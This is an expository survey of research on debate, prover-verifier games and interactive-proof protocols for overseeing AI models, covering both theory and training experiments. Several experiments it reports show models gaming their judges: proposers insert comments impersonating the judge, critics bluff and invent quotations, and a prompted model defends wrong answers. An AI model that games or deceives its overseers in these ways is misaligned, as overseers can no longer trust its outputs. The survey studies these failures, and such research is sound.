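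Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that questioning one prover works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who wins a board game if both sides play perfectly. If each side makes 10 moves and has 30 options every time, a written winning strategy has to cover about 590 trillion sequences of replies. Two opposing debaters can settle the question by playing a single game, and the checker only has to see who won. Irving and colleagues proved that debate also covers exactly PSPACE.

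Hammond and Adam-Day compare these formats and add one in which two provers cooperate. The provers can agree on a story beforehand, but the checker questions them separately and can look for contradictions.

| Format | Problems the checker can verify |
|---|---|
| One written proof | NP |
| One prover, several rounds of questions | PSPACE |
| Two opposed debaters | PSPACE |
| Two cooperating provers, questioned separately | NEXP, where a proof may be exponentially long |

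PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers think it is far larger. By this measure, a verifier can probably check far more problems by exchanging many messages with a prover than by receiving just one, but replacing the verifier's questions with an opposing prover adds nothing.

Hammond and Adam-Day put the one-message game of Anil and colleagues in the first row and note that Kirchner and colleagues use the same protocol. The limit did not matter for the grade-school experiments, because a verifier can check a few sums without a dialogue. It could matter for a claim such as "no input makes this program fail", where a single text might have to cover too many cases.

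### When an equilibrium is not a valid proof system

Anil and colleagues, and later Kirchner and colleagues in their Theorem 1, found that equilibria correspond to sound, complete protocols, assuming the verifier makes no errors. Hammond and Adam-Day allow some errors, and call a protocol valid if its highest chance of rejecting a true statement and its highest chance of accepting a false one add up to less than 1. Under this definition, some equilibria are not valid protocols, and some valid protocols are not equilibria.

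A valid protocol need not be an equilibrium. In one example, a valid verifier accepts a false statement with probability 3/8 after one message and 5/8 after another. A prover that sends the first message would gain by switching to the second.

An equilibrium need not be valid either, because the verifier minimises its average loss, and a low average can hide very poor judgement on rare problems. Suppose a verifier can use either of two rules, or choose between them at random:

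- The cautious rule accepts every true statement. It accepts a common false statement half of the time and never accepts a rare one.
- The shortcut judges every common statement correctly and every rare one wrongly.

Common statements make up 98% of the problems, and half of each kind are true. The cautious rule alone is valid, since its worst error rates are 0 and ½. But the verifier's average cross-entropy loss is lowest if it uses the shortcut 92% of the time. It then accepts rare false statements 92% of the time and rare true ones only 8% of the time. (Hammond and Adam-Day's own example for this direction does not work as printed, because the prover could do better than the strategy they take to be its best response.)

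Hammond and Adam-Day's remedy is the neural interactive proof, in which the verifier questions the prover over several rounds. It also changes the goal, making the verifier's loss the sum of its highest error rate on any true statement and its highest error rate on any false one. They prove that, with the verifier moving first and a suitable tolerance for small gains, the equilibria of this game are exactly the valid protocols. Training towards such an equilibrium is difficult because a developer has only a sample of statements, which may not include the ones the verifier handles worst.

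They also compared the formats on a practical task, deciding whether a Python program meets its specification. The data came from 4,877 programming problems, each with a correct solution and one in which GPT-4o-mini had planted a subtle bug, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier, and both trained on their own successful exchanges for eight rounds.

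Every format made the verifier somewhat more accurate than one trained alone. The largest gains, around 11%, came from questioning one prover over several rounds and from questioning two cooperating provers. In debate, the verifier rejected too many programs. Hammond and Adam-Day suspect this is because one debater only has to point to a single bug while the other has to defend every line. Their training method made the over-rejection worse because it kept only the exchanges in which the verifier judged correctly.

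In a second set of runs, they replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the correct ones during training. In every format, there were then fewer programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts, and debate did particularly well on this measure. The verifier trained alone also became much more accurate, so a poorly trained baseline may explain part of the original 11%. The results favour questions over a single message, but debate's ranking depends heavily on how the models are trained. The training also rewarded correct verdicts on average, whereas the theorem concerns the worst case.

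### Judgements without a formula

One prover and two debaters cover the same class of problems, but debate's supporters argue that this equality holds only for problems with an exact mathematical definition, and that a second model is useful for the rest. Shamir's proof turns each step of a computation into an equation and tests the equations at random points. If a step consists of asking a lawyer whether a clause is fair, there is no equation to test.

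Theorists call such a source of answers an oracle, or black box. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that may consult an arbitrary black box, although the corresponding theorem for debate still holds.

Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve every one. A single prover claims that they are all fine, and the verifier can ask the lawyer about only 100. If one clause is bad, a random sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it. Further questions to the prover don't help, because the verdict on one clause implies nothing about the others. An opposing prover that knows which clause is bad can name it, and the lawyer needs to read only that clause.

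In the original theorem for debate, the honest debater might have to carry out an exponentially long computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues remove this requirement with doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debaters need only moderate computing power and the verifier needs far less. Their main result for fixed judgements covers any computation of T steps that consults an oracle. An honest debater can win with work proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements does not depend on T.

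In one version, the first debater states where the computation stands halfway through, and the second says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single step is left. A computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. In another version, the first debater writes out the whole computation, the second points to one step, and the verifier examines only that step. This version uses cross-examination, in which the verifier can question separate copies of each debater.

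People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow human judgement to be random. In their example, a model reviews studies on caffeine and learning and must leave out those with clear methodological flaws. For each study, it estimates how many people would see such a flaw, say 75%. Its opponent can stop the debate at any estimate that looks wrong, and human raters then judge that one study. If the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%, the first model wins.

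The number of judgements now grows with the square of K, which measures how much the final answer changes when people's opinions shift slightly. It still does not grow with the length of the argument, but even with K equal to 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The constants could probably be reduced, since the protocol appears designed to keep the proof simple rather than to minimize the number of judgements.

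A more basic limitation is that the honest debater must produce an argument that people could have checked in full, given enough time. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every part works. After training, the debate continues without human judges, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues would trust the first model's output as long as the second raises no objection.

### A flaw that nobody can find

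Debaters could save most of that writing by expanding an argument only where they disagree. The first debater would divide its claim into subclaims, the second would challenge one of them, and they would then argue only about that subclaim. This recursive form of debate has a serious weakness, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can divide a false claim so that both sides know there is a mistake but neither can find it.

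*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by the same three researchers, uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. A quick test shows that the product of two very large primes is not itself prime, but finding its factors takes far too long. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can only guess which. If it challenges the wrong interval, it loses. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that arguments of this kind had also arisen, unplanned, in experiments with debate.

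In prover-estimator debate, the prover still divides its claim into subclaims, but the second player, the estimator, only states how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The prover gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong, by an amount that grows with the size of the estimate's error.

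Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, and both players can tell that exactly one is false but not which one. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover bets that one of these estimates is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. The estimator can also give the main claim a low probability, because one of the subclaims is false. The prover then earns little for its answer to the main question, because that part of its reward depends on the answer agreeing with an outcome drawn from the estimator's probability.

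*Avoiding Obfuscation* proves that an estimator with not much more computation than the prover can always find probabilities that the prover cannot profitably exploit. The guarantee is practical only if each claim has few subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's computation roughly quadruples with each additional subclaim.

This power to doubt everything can also defeat a correct argument. If an argument has 100 steps that must all hold, and the estimator treats them as independent and gives each a 99% chance, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. The honest prover may be unable to find a step where the estimate is far off. The theorem therefore assumes stability, which in the main result means that if no subclaim's probability changes by more than a small amount ε, the conclusion's probability changes by less than half of ε.

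Ordinary step-by-step proofs fail this condition. If a conclusion needs two certain steps and the estimator lowers each to 90%, the conclusion falls to 81%, a drop of 19 points when the condition allows only 5. A conclusion that needs any two of three independent pieces of evidence meets the condition, because lowering each piece from 100% to 90% leaves the conclusion at 97.2%. A scientific claim with several separate lines of support may therefore suit this kind of debate better than a long mathematical proof.

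If stability fails, an honest prover may lose with a correct answer, but a dishonest prover still cannot expect to win with a wrong answer. This protection is weaker when developers use voting to obtain stability, because the pieces of evidence must then be independent and the protocol cannot check that they are. For example, three studies that share the same faulty data would count as three votes.

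### Spot-checking a single prover

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two models with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of which tells the truth. Not every debate protocol needs equal abilities. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side can win against a far stronger opponent, as long as it can do the required work itself. The objection about truthfulness is harder to answer, because the theorems show what an honest debater can achieve, not that training will produce one. A sound one-prover protocol keeps out false claims even if the prover is dishonest.

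Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that such a protocol cannot work for every computation that consults a black box. Intuitively, as in the contract example, if the outcome depends on every judgement, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore look for restrictions under which one prover is enough.

Their first restriction is robustness, which means that the result stays the same even if a small share of the judgements is wrong. The verifier can therefore check a random sample. In the most efficient version, the prover records every question to the oracle and every answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents the prover from changing it later. The prover then gives a short cryptographic proof that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier picks entries at random and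 compares them with real judgements.

If the result can tolerate errors in 1% of the judgements, the verifier checks 200 entries, whether the record contains ten thousand or ten million. A prover that falsified more than 1% would go undetected at most 13.5% of the time, and three separate runs would reduce this to about 0.25%. If it falsified less than 1%, the result would still be right. The cryptography protects only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give versions that work against provers with unlimited computing power, but these require more work from the verifier.

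They argue that robustness is a natural condition, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes can change means little. They also suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority, could make many tasks robust. It would not make the contract review robust. If 101 lawyers judged each of the 10,000 clauses and all agreed, changing 51 of about a million answers would still reverse the verdict on one clause, and therefore on the contract. The tolerable share of errors would be about 0.005%, so the verifier would need to check around 40,000 answers. Sampling works against errors spread through a record, so an opponent is most useful when the result depends on one error in a known place.

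Robustness and stability are similar conditions, but the consequences differ when they fail. Prover-estimator debate needs stability so that a correct answer can win, while Chen and colleagues rely on robustness to prevent an incorrect answer from winning. A developer who wrongly assumed that a task was robust would therefore lose the protection against false claims.

Their second restriction is that the oracle's answers must follow a polynomial of low degree. The verifier then needs only one query, however many times the computation consults the oracle. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree at no more than 1,000 points, just as two different straight lines meet at most once. If the prover falsifies any answer, the polynomial it commits to will differ from the true one at almost every point, so checking a single random point will almost certainly expose it.

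Any database can in principle be encoded as a polynomial, but the verifier needs a trusted source for the polynomial's value at the random point. Human judges can't provide this value, because a random point usually doesn't correspond to any question a person could answer, so the result is more relevant to databases than to human judgement.

### Fixed verifiers and human ones

Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum instead train "self-proving" models, which answer a question and then prove the answer to a verifier whose rules people have written by hand. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains that soundness must hold against every possible prover, while training only has to make the model convincing on typical questions. A badly trained model would therefore fail to get its correct answers accepted, but would not become able to pass off wrong ones. This guarantee is stronger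 than the learned verifier of Kirchner and colleagues can give, but it is available only for problems that already have an interactive proof.

*Human-LLM Deliberation* replaces the algorithm with a person, who may make mistakes while checking. In its main example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has overlapping sessions. In each round, the organizer picks a requirement at random and compares the model's answer with the original records. The review ends if a check fails. Otherwise, the check adds evidence, and the organizer accepts the schedule once the total evidence reaches a threshold chosen to limit false acceptances.

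The bound on false acceptances holds however cleverly the model answers, but reaching it may take many checks. Random checks save effort only when each one has a good chance of exposing an error. With 100 requirements, an organizer who carries out 90% of checks correctly needs 332 passed checks to keep the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. Checking every requirement twice would take only 200 checks and, if the organizer's mistakes were independent, would miss a conflict 1% of the time.

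Checking a product of two matrices (tables of numbers) is a better case. A standard randomised test catches a wrong product at least half of the time and takes much less arithmetic than multiplying the matrices again. With assumed figures for human reliability, five such tests limit false acceptance to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for repeating the whole multiplication with the same total effort. The guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product is slightly lower, at 91.1% rather than 93.8%. None of this was tested with people.

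Two tests with language models used the 198 GPQA Diamond science questions. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told the right answer and instructed to defend a wrong one to Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. In the second, Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 9.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates are not estimates of the theoretical bound, because Haiku was not following the protocol's prescribed checks and Sonnet was only prompted to deceive, not trained against Haiku.

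### Which assumptions language models can meet

Language models are easy to cross-examine. A developer can ask a second copy of the debater the same question, or clear the earlier messages from the debater's context and ask it again. The copies may share misconceptions, but the theory already allows separately questioned provers to agree on a strategy in advance.

It is less certain that debaters can predict human judgement as accurately as doubly-efficient debate requires. A model trained on many opinions about ordinary contract clauses may predict a lawyer's verdict on a new one well. It has less evidence to draw on when the subject is new or experts have not settled on a view. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough. They also treat the human verdict as the standard of truth, so the theorem does not rule out mistakes that people would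 make even after careful thought.

The assumption that one debater is honest depends on training. A zero-sum reward favors each model for exposing the other's mistakes, but two copies of one model may overlook the same mistake, so neither would object to it. The one-prover theorems limit false acceptances without this assumption, but they depend on how reliably the verifier applies its rules. Most assume that it makes no mistakes, which is reasonable for an ordinary program. *Human-LLM Deliberation* allows mistakes as long as their rate stays below a known limit whatever the prover writes. A language model trained to score solutions isn't guaranteed to meet either condition.

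All these protocols also need a description of the task precise enough to define what counts as a step. Word problems have one, and so do literature reviews with written criteria for including studies. Many of the tasks for which people most want oversight lack such a description, because nobody knows how to carry them out. Chen and colleagues list this case among their open problems, since their verifier needs a description of the computation, which it is too weak to run itself.

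## Whether an opponent helps when a model is trained

Proofs about debate show what ideal players could achieve, but language models have to learn from rewards how to play. An opponent can take part in that training by supplying training data for the verifier, as in a prover-verifier game, or by arguing before the judge, as in debate.

In a prover-verifier game, a verifier trained on misleading solutions can still detect them after training ends. A debate judge usually doesn't change during training, so if the developer later uses the trained model without a critic, the only lasting benefit is what that model has learned.

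### An opponent in the verifier's training data

Removing the sneaky role is one way to find out what it contributes. Kirchner and colleagues came close to this in their score-only run, where the prover had no role and its only reward was the verifier's score.

This removed the sneaky prover role, but the verifier still had an opponent. A prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier will gradually start writing convincing mistakes, and the next verifier can learn from those much as it would from a sneaky prover's mistakes.

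The verifiers became harder to exploit, by an amount that depended on their size. Those with roughly 1/300 to 1/100 of the prover's pretraining compute improved most, while those with 1/1,000 or less, and one as large as the prover, improved less. Resistance to the score-only prover didn't always carry over to other attacks. When Kirchner and colleagues attacked the finished verifiers with provers trained only to be sneaky, later verifiers resisted longer only in some cases.

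People did not get measurably better at checking the score-only prover's solutions, but they did get better at checking the helpful prover's in the main study. This comparison is weak evidence that the sneaky role made the difference. The score-only figures come from the flawed pilot. The verifier also had about a thousandth of the prover's compute, and verifiers of that size gained less from this training. Finally, the solutions came from the end of each round, when the prover had just learned to fool the verifier and was mostly wrong, so there was little reason to expect its writing to become easier to check.

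A better test would keep the helpful role and remove only the sneaky solutions from the verifier's training data. Anil and colleagues did something similar with their toy networks, and the verifier trained with an honest prover accepted every false case under attack. It is unknown whether a language model verifier would fail as badly, because it would still train on the helpful prover's ordinary mistakes.

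### Early training with debate

Early experiments on debate training used questions about a story that the judge could not read. In 2023, Anthropic tried a design that combined features of debate and prover-verifier games. Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each argued for one of two answers, without seeing the other's argument. Each copy earned reward when the judge favoured its answer. The judge was trained at the same time on the correct answers, as a verifier is, but it read both arguments together.

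Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions without arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first had learned something about judging arguments. Each version of the judge faced the same range of debaters, so the gain came from training the judge. Stronger debaters had no clear effect on its accuracy.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed and trained only the debaters. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on earlier human verdicts. The debaters, based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, wrote pairs of speeches and were trained to prefer the one that made the judge more confident in their side. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, even though the debaters' reward did not depend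 on the correct answers. Training consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent produced no such rise.

Training also changed how the models argued. By the end, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as at the start. Consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more, though the fall in quotation was barely significant. Debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, which they had never trained against (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned to exploit the trained judge's quirks.

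Arnesen and colleagues then examined where debate's advantage came from:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
| Two consultants' opposing cases, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants' cases together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points came from hearing both sides. The other two could come from the debaters replying to each other or from their training against an opponent. Replies seem the less likely explanation, because judges did just as well with one-round debates, where neither side could respond to the other.

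Both experiments assigned each debater an answer. They can therefore show whether training makes debates more useful to a judge, but not whether it makes a model choose better answers, which is what matters if the model will answer alone.

### A proposer, a critic and a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this second question with competition-style mathematics problems. A proposer model writes a solution and chooses its own answer. A critic reads the solution and writes a short critique. A weaker judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right.

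One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself and did not change during training. The proposer started out slightly weaker than the judge but soon overtook it. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

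Kenton and colleagues compared this with two other kinds of training. In single-agent training, the judge saw only the problem and the solution. In the second kind, a program rewarded the proposer for matching the answer key, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. The table shows the highest accuracy on problems held out from training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
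|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic gained 2.1 points out of a possible 4.7:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

The share of the gap that debate recovered is less certain than it looks, because it depends on a single run with true answers. The share would have been about 57% if that run had peaked one point lower, and 37% if it had peaked one point higher. The evidence that debate peaked higher is stronger, because it comes from three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues put the probability at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

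### After the peak

The larger difference appeared later in training. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. Accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps when there was a critic.

A developer with an answer key could avoid the decline by stopping training when accuracy peaks. Without a key, the developer sees only the rising scores and can't tell that accuracy has begun to fall. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the sustained accuracy more important than the two extra points. Debate is meant for tasks without an answer key, where a method that works only if someone stops it at the right moment would be of little use.

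Whether accuracy holds up depends on how well the judge can still tell right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues measure this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Write TP and FP for the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN for the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. Then:

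MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose, as an illustration, that a proposer gets 75 of 100 answers right and learns to make nearly all of its solutions convincing:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 75 | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 25 | 10 | 22 |
| Average reward | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| MCC | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Extra reward for a right answer | 0.53 | 0.11 |

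The average reward has gone up, but a correct answer now earns only 0.11 more than a wrong one. The proposer therefore has much less incentive to improve its mathematics, and a persuasive trick that slightly lowers its accuracy may increase its reward. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic but stayed higher for much longer with one.

Without a critic, the proposer learned crude tricks, inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the proposer's steps. With a critic, the proposer did not learn to insert such comments, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

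Such a trick can spread quickly because it works on any problem. Kenton and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained on a fifth of the data. The proposer rewarded for true answers did noticeably worse on new problems, while the proposer rewarded by the judge lost much less of its reward. Skill at persuading the judge apparently carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics.

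To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues made the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, four times lower for debate. Only about half of each debate batch trained the proposer's solutions. Both differences would slow reward hacking even if the critic did nothing. A single-agent run at the lower rate would help separate these effects from the critic's. But slower learning does not easily explain why debate kept the proposer close to its best accuracy after the proposer had stopped improving. When Kenton and colleagues paired earlier versions of each player with later versions of the other, they found that the critic had largely stopped improving after about a quarter of training, and the proposer after about 40%.

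### Keeping the critic from winning unfairly

Debate also rewards the critic for exploiting the judge. In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this by default. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented it, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. However, some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

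The critic behaved the same way whether its prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions or to look for the strongest evidence against the proposer. Early in training it often conceded, but later it almost always attacked, since conceding a correct solution earned it no reward. It pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a number had to be real.

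The proposer also stopped following its instructions when they conflicted with the reward. When Kenton and colleagues told it to give wrong answers, accuracy started much lower but rose to a similar peak, with or without a critic. The sneaky prompt in a prover-verifier game has a lasting effect because the prover is rewarded for following it. In this experiment, the proposer could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a mistake. This was a mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead during training might not stop as easily as one following a prompt.

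Letting the proposer rebut the critic showed no benefit in preliminary runs with the usual judge, but it helped when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This judge could hardly solve a problem itself and was easy to exploit. A critic helped, and a critic followed by a rebuttal helped more, bringing accuracy almost up to the level that the usual judge had reached with a critic alone.

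The arguments were poor. The critic bluffed, invented quotations from the solution and wrote claims in capital letters, and the proposer replied with accusations of its own. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it read a rebuttal. The extra turn may have helped by prompting the judge to check the disputed point, even though neither side had learned to explain it well.

### Format without an opponent

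Kenton and colleagues also tried to make the judge's task easier without adding a critic. They required the proposer to write its solution in short numbered steps, which should help the judge check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary single-agent training and then fell faster. They suspect that meeting the format took effort away from solving the problem.

A numbered layout looks easy to check, but this training did not reward the proposer for writing steps that exposed its mistakes. The proposer could follow the format and still persuade the judge of a wrong answer. In a prover-verifier game, a verifier trained on misleading solutions is supposed to pressure the prover to write clearly, and this experiment did not include one.

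Showing the judge two solutions at once did not help either. The judge often preferred a solution for reasons unrelated to correctness, and the proposer learned to exploit those preferences even faster than in ordinary training. A correct solution might have revealed the mistake in an incorrect one, as the answer 45 does for a solution ending in 36, but a second solution doesn't point to the disputed step as a critic does.

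### Better solutions, worse critiques

A concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss had a similar design but a less encouraging result. It trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on easier competition problems with a weaker model as judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critics learned to attack every solution in harsh, emphatic language. In a version with more turns, critics agreed with the proposer at first, then denounced the solution in their final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

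Solutions improved while the judge got worse. This is possible because training compares a solution with other attempts at the same problem, so the judge only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts 30% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, it rejects most correct work, but the expected reward for a right answer is still three times that for a wrong one. A developer might tolerate this, but only if they want just the finished proposer and don't need to rely on the judge's verdicts. If the two roles share weights, the finished proposer has also been trained to bluff.

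Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, so the experimenters had weakened it by restricting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The word limit on critiques may matter at least as much, since critics also dominated the game in Kenton and colleagues' own runs without a limit. The Qwen results shown come from one random seed, so they are better evidence that this failure can happen than of how often it does.

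### Whether the critic has to learn

An opponent might help even if it isn't trained. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 with a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pairing. Picking the highest-scoring of several solutions imitates training the proposer, and picking the critique that most lowers the score imitates training the critic. This let the researchers strengthen either player without changing the other.

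On programming problems, picking solutions by the judge's score alone raised the scores but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the decline. On visual puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points even without a critic, and a critic raised it further. But using the most damaging of ten critiques rather than a random one made almost no difference on any of the three kinds of task. A rebuttal round helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs in Lean.

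One of the programming examples shows that a critique can convince the judge even when its own answer is wrong. The program uses a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a star with two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. The right answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first tip and then an average of four to reach the other. A weak critique also gave 6, so it missed the error, and the judge put the program's chance of being right at 59%. The strongest critique gave 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The program does fail on this case, but the critique's answer is also wrong.

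The overall result seems to conflict with that of Kenton and colleagues, who found that critics with fixed weights did no better than no critic and concluded that the critic must be trained alongside the proposer. The conflict may come from how each experiment strengthens the proposer. Picking the best of several solutions happens separately for each question, so the proposer cannot learn a trick that works on all of them. In reinforcement learning it can, and a fixed critic that misses the trick will keep missing it, while a critic that is also being trained could adapt.

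Both findings are tentative. Kenton and colleagues describe their runs with fixed critics as preliminary. Arcadia Alignment notes that its method becomes noisier as it selects more strongly, so it could have missed a small benefit from a better critic. It adds that such a benefit might appear only once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary critic. A follow-up analysis posted with the study suggests using the extra computation to average the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques, which improved accuracy considerably. Searching for the most damaging critique usually added little.

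### Why a capable critic may still fail to help

A critic may correctly identify a wrong answer and still fail to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training a critic with rewards based on the answer key. In one version, the critic classified a fixed proposer's answers as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it earned a reward only if the judge reached the right verdict, and it improved slowly.

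The critic therefore had more ability than the judge could use. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear training signal, or too unlikely to change its initial judgment. Either problem would limit debate even with an honest critic. It would also strengthen the incentive to bluff, because the ordinary reward is the same for a true objection and a false one that persuades the judge equally well.

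The judge's task may also have been harder than necessary. The judge was told to evaluate the final answer, not the reasoning. Even if the critic showed that a step was wrong, the judge couldn't be sure that the answer was wrong, and might have to solve the problem itself. The theoretical case for debate, by contrast, assumes that the judge can decide the outcome by resolving one disputed step.

### A game the models barely learned

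Prover-estimator debate is meant to handle arguments whose flaws nobody can locate, by having the second player estimate the probability of each subclaim. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play it on reading-comprehension questions. Both players started from the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger commercial models acted as the oracle and ruled on the final subclaims.

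The estimator assigned each subclaim a probability p of being true and learned to reduce its squared error, (y − p)², where y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if not. An estimator that always answers 50% has an error of 0.25 on every subclaim. The prover earned reward for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round.

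Neither player learned much. The estimator's error fluctuated without a clear downward trend, and its accuracy stayed near 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its output probabilities hardly differed from those of the original model. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better.

Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents "converge to degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator's weaknesses. The measurements don't support this, because the prover barely changed and so cannot have learned a new way to exploit the estimator. In discussing the results, they say, more plausibly, that a frozen prover would probably have behaved in much the same way. A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests a basic difficulty: the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator put most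 of them near 50%.

Guan and Hou interpret the failure as a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training, and say it is not merely a matter of scale. Yet they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among the likely causes. The experiment shows that a proof about equilibrium doesn't guarantee that training will reach that equilibrium. It provides little evidence about whether stronger models could learn the game, and it did not test hidden flaws, the problem that prover-estimator debate was designed to solve.

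### Comparing the two methods directly

These experiments are hard to set against one another because they measure different things:

| Study | Where the opponent enters | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Verifier's training data | Solution accuracy, verifier robustness, people's accuracy under a time limit |
| Anthropic | In front of a judge that also trains | Judge accuracy |
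| Arnesen and colleagues | In front of a fixed judge | Judge accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues | In front of a fixed judge | Solution accuracy, judge accuracy |
| Arcadia Alignment | In front of a fixed judge, with selection instead of training | Solution accuracy |
| Guan and Hou | Estimator's predictions | Estimator error, prover reward |

None of these studies trained the same model with both methods. Hammond and Adam-Day compared debate with a single message from a prover, but their provers argued about existing programs. They measured the verifier's accuracy, so their results cannot show which method would teach a model to write better or clearer programs.

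Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working as models grow more capable, because the critic improves along with the proposer. They are less hopeful about repeatedly updating the reward model, and prover-verifier training is one way to do that. Their experiments did not include prover-verifier training, so debate's advantage over it remains a prediction.

A fair test would also have to account for the answer key. Prover-verifier training uses one throughout, while Kenton and colleagues' debate runs used one only to measure accuracy. If a key is available and only accuracy matters, a developer can reward correct answers directly, which did best in both Kirchner and colleagues' and Kenton and colleagues' experiments. Developers add a verifier to make solutions easier to check, but none of the debate experiments in the table measured how easily people could check solutions.

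Debate training could plausibly make a model's solutions more legible, since the critic can attack any step the proposer skips. Kenton and colleagues also prompted their proposer to make its reasoning easy for a weaker judge to follow, but it was still taking shortcuts late in training. To test this, researchers could train the same starting model in four ways: for correct answers alone, against a fixed judge, in a debate, and in a prover-verifier game. They could then give people the finished solutions to check without the critiques, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each model and the same time limit.
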